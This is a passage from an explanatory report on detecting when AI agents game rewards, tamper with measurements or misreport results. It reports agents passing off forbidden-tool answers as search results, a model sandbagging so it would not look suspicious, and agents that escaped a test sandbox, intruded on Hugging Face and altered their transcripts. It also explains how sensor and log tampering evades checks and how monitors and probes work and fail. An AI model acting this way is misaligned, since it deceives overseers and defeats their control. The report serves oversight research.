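The theorem shows that the agent can learn the true reward, but not that the agent will pursue it. An agent that pursued only the observed point would still choose test mode, even if it had learned the point was false.

### What training has rewarded

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, tested the effect of a partial view on three small language models. The models answered questions using a search tool, but could also use a forbidden tool that gave access to correct answers. When training rewarded only the outcome, use of the forbidden tool rose from under 1% to more than 99% in all three models. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, they also presented the forbidden tool's output as the result of an ordinary web search.

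The results varied more in a role-playing test of whether agents would admit mistakes or hidden aims. The same training method, which used outcome-based rewards, raised the rate of deception from 88% to 93% in one model but lowered it from 81% to 77% and from 69% to 31% in the other two.

Such behaviour also appears when nobody sets out to study it. *Maco-RL* (2026), which describes a method for training agents on a mixture of tasks, reports that models found and copied leaked solutions to coding problems. In one early run, the model did this in 12% of all attempts on one set of problems and in 43% of the attempts that earned a reward. Training therefore reinforced many attempts in which the model hadn't solved the problem itself.

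*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related DeepSeek models on the same tasks. According to the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), the version with additional reinforcement learning exploited flaws in the tasks or their scoring 13.9% of the time, compared with 0.6% for the other. The survey calls the comparison suggestive because it covers only one model family. Such behavior may not require training on the particular task. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading models scored well on the visible reward but poorly on hidden safety goals in its simple simulated worlds, without having been trained on them.

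A model may repeat a trick that happened to score well, or it may work out what its grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested for the second possibility, using versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run without safety training. The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's said the reverse. The copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and finishing a coding task.

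A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents favoured finishing the task, and 9% when they favoured honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Beliefs about the grader had a much larger effect later in training.

Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model considered what someone might infer from the result, which goes beyond exploiting a gap in the evaluator's view.

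Task difficulty may also contribute. In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) identified an internal signal in three models that grows as a task goes badly. On difficult or impossible coding tasks, it rose before the models cheated. Weakening the signal moderately made one model cheat less, but weakening it too much made the model interpret failing tests as passing. An overseer could then get a false report from a model that had misread the result and wasn't trying to deceive.

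The effects may extend beyond the original task. Anthropic found that models that learned to cheat in its real training environments later misbehaved in unrelated situations, as described in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). Better training may help. In its 2026 assessment of security incidents involving its models, Anthropic reported that biased reasoning had become less common across its production models and suggested that updated training environments were responsible. But its pre-release checks had not warned of misalignment as severe as that in the incidents.

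### Which premises hold for current agents

| Argument | Premise | Does it hold for language-model agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Lang and colleagues | The evaluator sees only part of the work | Often, because agents use tools in the background and people rarely read a full record |
| | The evaluator doesn't know the agent's policy | Yes |
| | The agent can affect what the evaluator sees | It depends on the agent's permissions and on whether the evaluator relies on its report |
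| | Evaluators choose by estimated value, and the same events always give the same log | Only roughly |
| Emmons and colleagues | The agent shares the overseer's goals | Nobody can assume this, and the o3 results count against it for models without safety training |
| | The agent knows things that the overseer doesn't | Usually |
| | The agent can't explain itself freely | Mostly not, although overseers have limited time to read explanations |
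| | People make mistakes when choosing | Yes |
| Everitt and colleagues | Some rewards are wrong | Yes, as the leaked solutions show |
| | The agent gets no independent information about those rewards | Often, if a single automatic test determines the reward, but developers can add separate reviews |

The agent's access to the evidence is the easiest premise to change. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) gave a model permission to alter its own evaluator to study cheating, but notes that restricting permissions is generally simpler than changing the model's internal workings. After the early run, *Maco-RL* removed the leaked solutions it had identified and protected the test files. These measures don't stop an agent from leaving things out of its report, as Li and colleagues' agents did when they passed off the forbidden tool's answers as search results.

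## Detecting tampering when every measurement agrees

The plant's agent gets a reward whenever the feed reaches 100 tonnes an hour. Suppose the true flow is 90, and the agent can alter the data from the transmitter, from the first product meter and from a camera that shows the overseer the dial. It adds 10 to each. The overseer sees 100 on both feed instruments and 60 and 41 on the product meters, instead of the genuine 90, 90, 50 and 41. χ² is 0.25 for both sets of readings, far below the threshold of 5.99, so no test raises an alarm and nobody has a reason to go and check the pipe in person.

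Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, meaning that every measurement indicates success but the outcome did not occur. From the readings alone, the overseer can't distinguish it from a real positive, where the outcome did occur, just as they can't detect an outsider whose false values obey the balances. But the overseer may be able to examine the agent itself. To make the instruments agree on a false value, the agent probably had to compute what they would show and how this differed from the real flow.

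### Asking the AI what it knows

Researchers call such information latent knowledge. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, published *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu on how to get it out of a model. In the report's main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault that the owners watch through a camera. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each plan the AI might carry out, and the owners approve plans that end with the diamond on the screen. One such plan keeps thieves out, while another lets a thief take the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the lens. The predicted video is the same for both plans, although a good predictor probably had to keep track of the diamond to predict the video accurately.

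The owners could train the predictor to report whether the diamond is still there, but they can only reward correct answers when they know the truth. In those cases, reporting the truth earns the same reward as reporting what a person watching the video would believe. The two strategies give different answers only when the video is misleading, and then the owners don't know which answer to reward.

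Roger and colleagues expect that simply asking a language model would fail for a similar reason. Its training text is full of what people believe, but contains no cases where a correct answer required more understanding than any human has.

They think measurement tampering is one of the easier forms of the problem, because it involves several measurements of a concrete outcome that people can check fairly soon. An AI that runs a power plant might buy electricity and resell it instead of generating any, or hack the electricity meters. Both tricks have short-term effects that people could measure. The approach would not help with an AI that deliberately did poor research that people could judge only years later.

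### The tampering benchmark

To test whether a detector can find fake positives, Roger and colleagues built four datasets. Each example consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome. In the trusted set, the measurements always match the outcome, because people understand these cases well enough to rule out tampering. In the untrusted set, they may not match, and the detector never sees the true outcomes during training. A developer would face this situation after training an AI to imitate people and then using reinforcement learning, which can lead to actions nobody fully understands.

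| Dataset | True outcome | Measurements | Trusted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond is still in the vault after a short program has run | The contents' shine, hardness and printed description | Programs built only from simple actions that can't fool the measurements |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story reaches its profit target | What an auditor would find on the bank's website, by phoning the bank and in the transaction records | Stories in very simple English |
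| Text properties | A passage meets the last condition on a list | Whether an edited version contains positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Passages without edits that imitate these three properties |
| Function correctness | A program does what its description requires | Between 5 and 10 test cases | Programs of four lines or fewer |

In one diamond example, a piece of code called the protector rewrites two of the vault's functions so that one always reports a diamond's shine and the other always prints "Diamond". It also adds a rock as hard as a diamond. When another piece of code, the robber, removes the diamond, all three measurements still come out positive. Fake positives make up 10% of the untrusted training examples in this dataset and real positives 40%, so one in five apparent successes is false.

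Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements from the text. A good predictor will predict success for a fake positive, since the measurements indicate success. But its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, may also contain the true outcome. Most of the techniques look for it with a probe, a simple formula that turns a weighted sum of activations into a score.

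| Technique | Training | Why fake positives might stand out |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted fine-tuning | Adjust the whole model on trusted examples only | The model may learn to recognise the outcome itself |
| Plain prediction | Train the model to predict measurements on all examples | It may be less confident when success depends on a trick |
| Trusted probe | Freeze the predictor and train a new probe on trusted examples | The probe may find the predictor's representation of the outcome |
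| Evidence of tampering | Train a probe to separate trusted examples from untrusted ones whose measurements conflict | Complete tampering may resemble partial tampering inside the predictor |
| Dirtiness | Train a probe to separate trusted successes from untrusted ones, real and fake together | Fake successes may look stranger than real ones |
| Concept erasure | Remove the direction in the activations that shows whether all measurements will be positive, then train a probe on trusted examples | The probe can't fall back on whether things will look good |
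| Exclusion | Train the model further, but without teaching it to predict overall success on untrusted examples where every measurement is positive | The model gets no practice in treating a completed trick as a success |

The first two are the simple baselines. The "evidence of tampering" probe uses cases where measurements conflict to look for tampering that leaves them all in agreement. At the plant, the overseer would collect data from hours when someone closely supervised the agent and from hours when the meters conflicted. A probe trained to distinguish the two might then score an hour as suspicious even though every meter agreed.

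A detector's score is its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The table also shows how well the predictor forecasts the measurements, using its AUROC for separating positive measurements from negative ones.

| Dataset | Forecasting one measurement | Forecasting whether all are positive | Separating real from fake positives |
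|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | 0.97 | 0.93 | Four techniques beat the baselines, with 0.93 for evidence of tampering, 0.91 for dirtiness and 0.89 for exclusion |
| Generated stories | 0.92 | 0.91 | Evidence of tampering does best but is far from perfect, and some techniques rank fakes above real successes |
| Text properties | 0.84 | 0.75 | Evidence of tampering clearly beats the baselines |
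| Function correctness | 0.77 | 0.80 | Nothing clearly beats the baselines |

For comparison, Roger and colleagues also trained a probe on the true outcomes, which no real overseer would have. They give conflicting accounts of the diamond results, saying in one passage that the best techniques came close to this probe's performance and in another that they fell well short of it. On the other three datasets, the best techniques performed clearly worse than the probe.

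A detector with an AUROC of 0.93 can still make many errors. If the scores of real and fake successes followed two normal curves of equal width, a detector set to let through 5% of the fakes would reject about a third of the real successes. With the diamond data's mix of examples, fakes would fall from 20% of the accepted successes to about 2%. That trade-off could be worthwhile when choosing what to reward in training. But nearly three in five of the rejected successes would be real, so a rejection would be a poor basis for accusing an agent of tampering.

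Choosing the threshold is also harder than the AUROC suggests. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) examines detectors that read a model's internals to spot jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). For one family of attacks on Llama-2, a detector caught 11% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and 100% at 7.6%. On another model, the share caught ranged from none to all depending on the detector's reference examples, while the overall AUROC stayed fairly stable.

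### When conflicting measurements are a good guide

Training on conflicts makes sense if they usually come from tampering. In the diamond dataset they do, because a robber who takes the diamond without tampering makes all three measurements negative, so they agree. In the function dataset, a program with a bug often passes some tests and fails others, so the probe learns to recognise ordinary bugs. In the plant, a stuck dial also conflicts with the other meters without any tampering, and a probe trained on many such hours would mostly learn to recognise stuck dials.

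The probe can also learn the wrong thing from genuine tampering. Roger and colleagues made a version of the stories in which the text states whether the auditor will find evidence of interference, and the probe failed on it. It had apparently learned to recognise tampering that the auditor would notice, which doesn't help detect tampering that nobody would notice. Training a whole model from scratch on the same comparison worked much better, with an AUROC of 0.9 to 0.95 for some variants. Roger and colleagues suspect that learning to predict measurements had made the original model track whether anyone would find evidence.

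Training may also remove the examples the probe needs. An agent that gets no reward when its meters conflict will produce fewer and fewer conflicts, and the remaining ones may come from the least skilful attempts at tampering. Roger and colleagues suggest having people create examples of partial tampering, or training a copy of the agent with a weaker penalty for conflicts where it can do little harm.

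The detectors performed about as well on types of action left out of the training data, and when the researchers replaced the keywords in the code with arbitrary letters. But the researchers had written the tampering by hand or prompted GPT-4 to invent it, and no AI was trying to get past the detector. If a developer used a detector's score as a reward, training would favour both honest work and tampering that the detector missed. The 2023 results do not show which of these the AI would learn.

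### Do success and tampering work differently?

A more ambitious idea is to examine why the measurements agree. The four instruments normally agree because they all respond to the same flow, but after tampering they agree because the agent chose numbers that fit together. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, written by Christiano, argues that a model which predicts the readings may arrive at its predictions differently in the two cases. If so, a detector could learn how the model normally produces its predictions and raise an alarm when it produces them in some other way. This approach, which Christiano named mechanistic anomaly detection, needs no examples of tampering, whether complete or partial.

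The approach assumes that a computer can tell the two mechanisms apart in a reasonable time. Christiano's best example of how this might fail comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime by picking a smaller number a and computing

aⁿ mod n

which is the remainder when n divides aⁿ. If n is prime, the result is always a. Most other numbers fail quickly. The number 341 is 11 × 31 and passes with a = 2, but fails with a = 3.

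A few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because, by coincidence, subtracting 1 from each factor gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So primes and Carmichael numbers pass the same test for different reasons, and the result doesn't show which reason applies.

In the analogy, a prime stands for a real success, the Fermat test for the sensors, and a Carmichael number for successful tampering. Someone who picked large numbers at random and kept those that passed the test would nearly always get primes. But if they also required a property that is rare among primes and common among Carmichael numbers, they might get mostly Carmichael numbers. Similarly, an AI that searches for plans with good predicted readings could find mostly plans that tamper with the sensors, if honest plans that meet the target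 are hard to find and tampering is easy.

There are better tests for primes, such as the Rabin–Miller test. It uses the fact that, when n is an odd prime, 1 and n − 1 are the only positive numbers below n whose squares leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For n = 561, the number 67 also has this property, because 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1. Computing 2¹⁴⁰ mod 561 gives 67, which shows that 561 is not prime. But people knew the Fermat test for centuries before they found tests like this one in the 1970s, and there is no obvious way to derive the better tests from it automatically. An AI developer could similarly have an excellent predictor but no way to learn to distinguish tampered measurements from genuine ones.

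Christiano knew of no two clearly different mechanisms that cannot be told apart efficiently. He considered this weak evidence that no such pair exists, partly because nobody had defined "different mechanisms" precisely enough to search for one. He gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of this claim is true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering.

If the claim is false, ARC expects the trouble to extend well beyond anomaly detection. Training a model to answer honestly would fail, because the model couldn't learn to recognise the difference, and studying its internals would fail because there would be no usable difference to find. In a sense the AI itself wouldn't know whether it was tampering. Christiano discusses three ways out:

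- Engineers could make the sensors so robust that tampering is harder than doing the task. This would leave people depending on the defenders always being stronger, and an AI that took over the computers storing the data could still change everything at the end.
- They could make the sensors robust enough that nobody tampers with them by accident, and then look for signs of deliberate tampering in the part of the AI that proposes plans.
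- They could check separately that the AI understands its situation well enough to know when it is tampering, and use methods that only work in that case.

### Anomaly detectors in practice

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, has tested a simpler version of the idea. It trained "quirky" language models that answer as accurately as they can when the prompt begins with one set of names, such as Alice, and use an unreliable rule of thumb when it begins with another, such as Bob. The group trained the detector on easy questions with names from the first set, then tested whether it could pick out answers based on the rule of thumb when the questions were hard and the names were new.

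The best detector that judged each answer as it arrived used the Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (a − μ)ᵀS⁻¹(a − μ)

Here a is the list of activations, μ is their average on trusted examples, and S describes how they normally vary together. The formula is the same as in the global test for gross errors, but it measures unusual activations instead of imbalances between meters. The average AUROC was 0.87, compared with 0.94 for a detector that could first collect many unlabelled test examples.

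Results varied widely between datasets. The distance score was nearly perfect on most of them, at 0.988 or more, but none of the methods reliably separated Alice from Bob on science questions or judgements of a text's sentiment. The answer was "true" for more than 95% of the easy science questions and "false" for more than 95% of the hard ones, so ordinary hard questions may have looked as unusual as Bob's answers.

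A newer method measures influence instead of distance. It estimates how well a small set of trusted examples can account for an output, and treats outputs they can't account for as anomalous. On a standard benchmark of image models with backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training), it scored an average of 0.93 out of 1, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. It also improved detection in language models, including some altered to hide the backdoor from detectors that look at activations. However, these tests each used a particular trigger, while an agent that tampers with a plant's meters may do it differently each time.

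It is also unclear what should count as anomalous. A former ARC researcher gives the example of an AI that uses a swarm of tiny robots to save the diamond from a thief attacking the vault with a similar swarm. The diamond is really there, but nothing similar happened in the trusted examples. The researcher suspects that much smaller changes, such as a thief using a new kind of drill, would also cause false alarms. At the plant, an agent that raised the flow by starting a pump it had never used might look as unusual as one that altered a meter.

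### What half-finished tampering looks like

ARC's proposed answer to the problem of harmless novelty relies on tampering being fragile. If an AI carries out only half of a tampering plan, the sensor readings may conflict, whereas they still agree after half of an honest plan, even if the outcome is bad. An overseer could therefore check for tampering by using a predictor to estimate what the sensors would show if the AI had left out some of its actions.

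The table applies this to the agent that changed three readings at the plant.

| Changes carried out | Transmitter | Dial on camera | Product meters | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 | 50 and 41 | 0.25 |
| Transmitter only | 100 | 90 | 50 and 41 | 16.5 |
| Transmitter and dial | 100 | 100 | 50 and 41 | 20.3 |
| All three | 100 | 100 | 60 and 41 | 0.25 |

Six combinations include some but not all of the three changes, and each gives a χ² of at least 16.5, well above the threshold of 5.99. By contrast, suppose an agent really raised the flow to 100 by opening a valve and starting a new pump. If it had done only one of these, the flow might have been 94, but all the instruments would have shown about 94 and χ² would have stayed low, however unfamiliar the pump was. The "evidence of tampering" probe rests on the same intuition, but here the overseer doesn't have to wait for an agent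 to botch a tampering attempt.

The former ARC researcher calls the idea clever and possibly useful, but doubts it is a general solution. Checking every combination of actions quickly becomes impossible, since 30 actions have more than a billion combinations. The researcher expects that a smarter search could avoid this, but two other objections are more serious.

Removing some of the agent's actions from its plan may not expose tampering if the agent uses an accomplice. Suppose the agent hires a contractor to alter all three readings. The readings all change if the agent messages the contractor and all stay true if it doesn't, so no partial version of the plan makes the meters conflict. Overseers could instead remove parts of the explanation for why the plan works, such as "the contractor will change the transmitter". But honest plans also depend on facts like the strength of gravity, and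 nobody knows whether removing those would make the predicted readings conflict too.

Outside attackers cause the opposite error. If an intruder tries to falsify the three readings and the agent blocks each attempt, leaving out one of the agent's actions would let one false reading through. The readings would then conflict, and the test would flag the agent even though it had only protected them. Roger and colleagues recognise the same weakness in methods that look for evidence of tampering, and the former researcher knows of no proposed solution.

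Another obstacle is practical. An overseer could delete sentences from a plan written in plain English and run the predictor again, but if the agent's plans are in a form that only machines can use, somebody would have to remove or disturb parts of them without knowing what those parts mean. The researcher thinks experiments of this sort, including adding noise to a model's activations and watching for signs of deception, are promising in their own right.

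### Translating a model's internals into text

Overseers already read what agents write about their own reasoning, but an agent may be able to alter that record. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research investigated, relying mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports METR's finding that the agents expected a scorer to look at their transcripts and had researched how to forge, change or erase them. They had tampered with parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated. These changes were small, but METR couldn't rule out that it had missed more skillful ones.

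Henry argues that investigators should also be able to read what a model computes. In this case they couldn't, because neither METR nor OpenAI's own researchers could run the main model afterwards. An overseer who wants this kind of evidence would have to record activations while the model is running or keep a working copy of it.

Activations are long lists of numbers, so somebody has to interpret them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a way to translate them into ordinary text. One copy of a language model receives an activation and writes a short description. Another copy receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training rewards the pair for a close match:

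loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ the rebuilt one. A description that leaves out important information makes the activation harder to rebuild. After training, the rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

The method gave Anthropic useful leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a prompt in English, and the descriptions suggested that the model had inferred the user was really a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers. In another test, they edited a description so that the planned rhyme was "mouse" instead of "rabbit", rebuilt the activation from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, so the descriptions captured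 something that affects what the model does.

The translations can also show when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) reports signs of this in 26% of transcripts from SWE-bench, a standard set of programming tasks, and in under 1% of real conversations. An overseer who judged an agent only by its behaviour on such tasks might overestimate how well it behaves in real use.

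But the training requires only that a description help rebuild the activation, not that it be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions sometimes contain false details. When a text mentioned a royal dynasty, for example, a description might name a king who didn't appear in the text. The general theme was usually right, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring words was more likely to be true. So if a description of the plant agent's activations mentioned a falsified transmitter, the overseer should first check whether the idea recurred, and then inspect the transmitter.

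Nobody can check directly what a model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this indirectly by changing the prompts. When they made a test more realistic, the tool's descriptions mentioned a test less often, as expected if the descriptions reflected the model's view of its situation. They also gave the tool to AI agents investigating a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Dubach puts the success rate at only 12% to 15%, though that is four to five times the rate for the alternatives.

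Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, give preliminary results for another tool for reading activations, which lists the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. The tool shows intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier versions did. At the plant, one such step might be computing the true flow before producing a false report.

These tools are needed more as newer models become able to do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain neural networks completely towards uses that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. Lindsey writes that such changes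 make it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. But the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood and that some of the most useful may get worse as AI develops.

An imperfect tool of this kind could still help an overseer decide when to check the plant in person. If the activations suggested tampering while every meter agreed, the overseer would have good reason to weigh what the feed pipe delivers. Even if the activations showed no sign of tampering, the overseer should still weigh it occasionally, on days the agent can't predict.

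## How well AI agents read and report data

An agent can give its overseer a wrong figure for the feed without tampering with anything. It may misread the transmitter, or correctly read a transmitter that is wrong. It may notice a problem and leave it out of its report, or have the right figure and abandon it once the overseer mentions 90. How much weight its reading deserves depends on which of these failures are likely, and a check that catches one will often miss the others.

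### Misreading the record

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute, such as how many mugs in a photograph have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and each model tried every question six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but their chance of answering all four variants in a group correctly, four times each, averaged 85.8%.

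Visual perception errors caused 73% of the wrong answers, although only 58% of the questions included an image. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. In more than half of the counting errors, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. A similar error in the feed transmitter reading, such as 101 instead of 100, would pass every test for gross errors but would also do little harm.

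The 73% is a share of the remaining errors, so it doesn't measure how often a model misreads an image in normal use. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model got wrong in mid-2026, and they used an AI judge to assign the causes of the errors.

Asking the same model again exposes only some of these errors. Over four tries at each question, GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable model in the test, was right every time on 97.5% of questions, failed every time on 2.1%, and had mixed results on the remaining 0.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was right every time on 87.8% and failed every time on 5.8%, so repetition would have exposed about half of the questions it failed at least once.

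An overseer can't easily guess which readings an agent will get wrong, either. Questions that all four human testers solved were no easier for the models than questions that one tester missed. Models sometimes express doubt when they are wrong, but how often depends on the developer. Anthropic's models hedged in 39% of their wrong answers, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Kelly and colleagues didn't count hedges in correct answers, so we don't know whether hedged answers are more likely to be wrong.

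Until recently, models were poor at reading instruments. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), by the FlagEval team at the Chinese research institute BAAI, tested 18 models on 2,442 images. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 30.2% of the real photographs correctly. It got the unit right in 96% of them, but models tended to misjudge the pointer's position or confuse neighbouring tick marks. Gemini 2.5 Pro read 80% of digital displays correctly, but only 31.5% of dials and 4% of instruments that combine several kinds of scale. Some models also defaulted to typical readings. One version of Qwen answered "10:10", the time that clocks in advertisements usually show, for 73% of the real clock photographs.

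Half a year later, Graesser and Xu reported 93% for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 on a different set of instruments. Moving pointers were still a problem. Fu and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.4 Thinking and Gemini 3 Pro and concluded that none was reliable enough for safety-critical monitoring.

In the dispute over the feed, the agent had the easier job because it read an electronic transmitter. If it received the number as data, it had no image to misread. The overseer would have had much better reason to suspect a misreading if the agent had been the one reading the dial.

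### Accepting a false record

An agent can read data perfectly and still be wrong if it believes whatever an instrument or program returns. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* by falsifying what three kinds of tool returned to 14 models. For example, they replaced the current German chancellor with a former one in search results. The last column covers only questions the model had answered correctly without the tool.

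| Tool | What the researchers changed | False content in the final answer | The same, where the model had been right without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Replaced the answer with a wrong but plausible one | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Another AI that summarises documents | Replaced one main claim with a false one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Program that runs calculations | Multiplied or divided each number by up to 2, and reversed half of the signs | 35.5% | 33.5% |

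Most of the 14 models were small or inexpensive, but on a subset of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 also adopted roughly half of the false answers, and between 33% and 40% when they had known the right one. The models adopted absurd answers less often. When the search results gave an answer that belonged to a different question, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, the models repeated it 12.6% of the time.

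Six of the models adopted 40% of the false results that came from their own calculation tool, but less than 2% when the user presented the same output. The two set-ups differed in other ways too, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it suggests that an agent may scrutinize a figure less when it comes from an instrument than when it comes from a person.

False evidence can leave an agent worse off than no evidence. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) kept the instructions, permitted actions and number of steps the same, and varied only whether the tool returned true evidence, misleading evidence or nothing relevant. The scores run from 0 to 100. For questions, they measure how much the wording of the answer overlaps with that of the correct one, and for the other two tasks they are the percentage of correct answers.

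| Model and task | True evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions that need several searches | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-4o, the same kind of questions | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fact-checking | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, arithmetic with a calculator | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The middle column is important because it shows that these agents would have done better to ignore the tool entirely. Without it, we could conclude only that bad evidence spoils the benefit of having a tool. The damage was much smaller when only the early results were misleading and later searches returned good ones. In that case, Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1 on the questions. These models are old, and Yang and colleagues' results are a better guide to how often newer ones go along with a false result.

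An agent at the plant is in a weaker position than any of these models. A model may have learned in training who the chancellor is, but the agent can get this hour's flow only from measurements. If the transmitter's reading is in doubt, the agent has to use other instruments, as the flow balances do.

Unlike Yang and Zhang, who planted errors, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RSure-Agent*, counted errors that arose on their own in 1,229 runs of agents that analyse satellite and aerial images. These agents call tools to find objects, count them and measure areas. Across three benchmarks, 88% to 92% of the tasks depended on a tool's result. In 23% to 41% of those tasks, at least one result was wrong although the tool had run normally, and the error reached the final answer in 82% to 93% of the affected tasks.

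Agents are good at responding to obvious breakdowns. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models on 24 multi-step tasks over 1,920 trials, and made one tool call go wrong in most trials. Sometimes the tool returned an error message because it had timed out, disappeared or changed the name of an input. In other trials it returned a plausible but wrong result, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60%.

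The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials where the call returned an error message and in 58.8% of trials where it returned a wrong value without one. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the call succeeded, so part of the 58.8% probably reflects a general tendency to report problems. Models that reason at length before acting noticed problems about 9 percentage points less often than the standard versions from the same families.

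The quiet errors hardly affected whether the agents completed their tasks. Kraishan points out that a wrong value that an agent only reads changes what it reports, but not what it does to the system it works on. An overseer who checked only whether the task was done would therefore miss the error. At the plant, a transmitter that reads 10 too high is a quiet failure, while a dead transmitter is a loud one that the agent would very likely report.

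### Noticing a problem and leaving it out

Kraishan judged whether an agent had noticed a problem from what it wrote next, so an agent that noticed a problem but didn't mention it counted as having missed it. Yang and colleagues could also read some models' reasoning. In the runs where two Qwen models adopted a false calculation, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time and contained the correct value in roughly two thirds of cases or more. But across all 14 models, only 4.2% of the final answers that adopted a false search result or calculation included a warning. Excluding Muse Glimmer, which warned in about half of the runs where it adopted a false search result, the figure was 1.5%.

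Something similar happens when there is nothing to read. *To See or To Please* (Hong and Quan, 2026) asked each of nine open-weight models 1,000 questions about photographs, then replaced each photograph with a black image. On average, the models invented content in about 47% of their answers. To test whether a model had detected the missing picture, Hong and Quan measured whether statements such as "the image is black" became more probable and whether the model's predictions for its own answer shifted.

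In 28.1% of cases, both had happened and the model still invented an answer. In 47.8%, it had registered the change and either refused to answer or pointed out that the image was black. Human annotators, who saw the answers but not the measurements, agreed on codes for 25 of the invented answers. In 20 of these, they found no hint that anything was wrong with the picture.

The models differed widely. The two Qwen3-VL models refused 93% and 98% of the time, while Pixtral-12B registered that the image was black but still invented an answer in 72% of cases. Within the Qwen2.5-VL generation, the larger model did worse, with the share of such inventions rising from 26% in the 7-billion-parameter version to 40% in the 72-billion one. Hong and Quan call this behaviour "visual sycophancy", but nobody in their experiment pressed the models for a particular answer, so the results are better evidence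 about reporting than about sycophancy. If the camera over the dial went dark, some agents would tell the overseer, and others would report an invented flow.

On longer tasks, evidence that contradicts an agent's error may be in its input for many steps. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude read the full records of 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents and trace each failure back to its first error. In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. The agents acted on this evidence in only 7. In 41 runs no agent ever mentioned it, although it was in their input, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent assigned to verify the distances to some gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

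The study shows that the record of a failed run often contains a warning that the final report lacks, which is a reason to read the record. It doesn't show that agents in general ignore nine contradictions in ten, because every run in the sample had failed, and runs in which an agent used the evidence well are more likely to have succeeded and so been left out. Wang and colleagues also didn't have a person check Claude's annotations.

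They also found a fault they could identify without an annotator's judgment. In 25 of 58 runs by one team of agents, no agent wrote the final answer. A content filter had stopped the lead agent, and the program running the experiment then printed an answer itself. So it's worth an overseer checking that an agent wrote the report before accusing the agent of misreporting.

### Giving up a correct reading

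The remaining failure occurs only when an overseer triggers it. In *Talked Out of the Truth*, Islam, Okuyama and colleagues (2026) started with 462 questions about images, covering clocks, pathology slides, mathematical figures and social stereotypes. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly, then told the model that a particular wrong answer was right, either in the same message as the question or after the model had answered.

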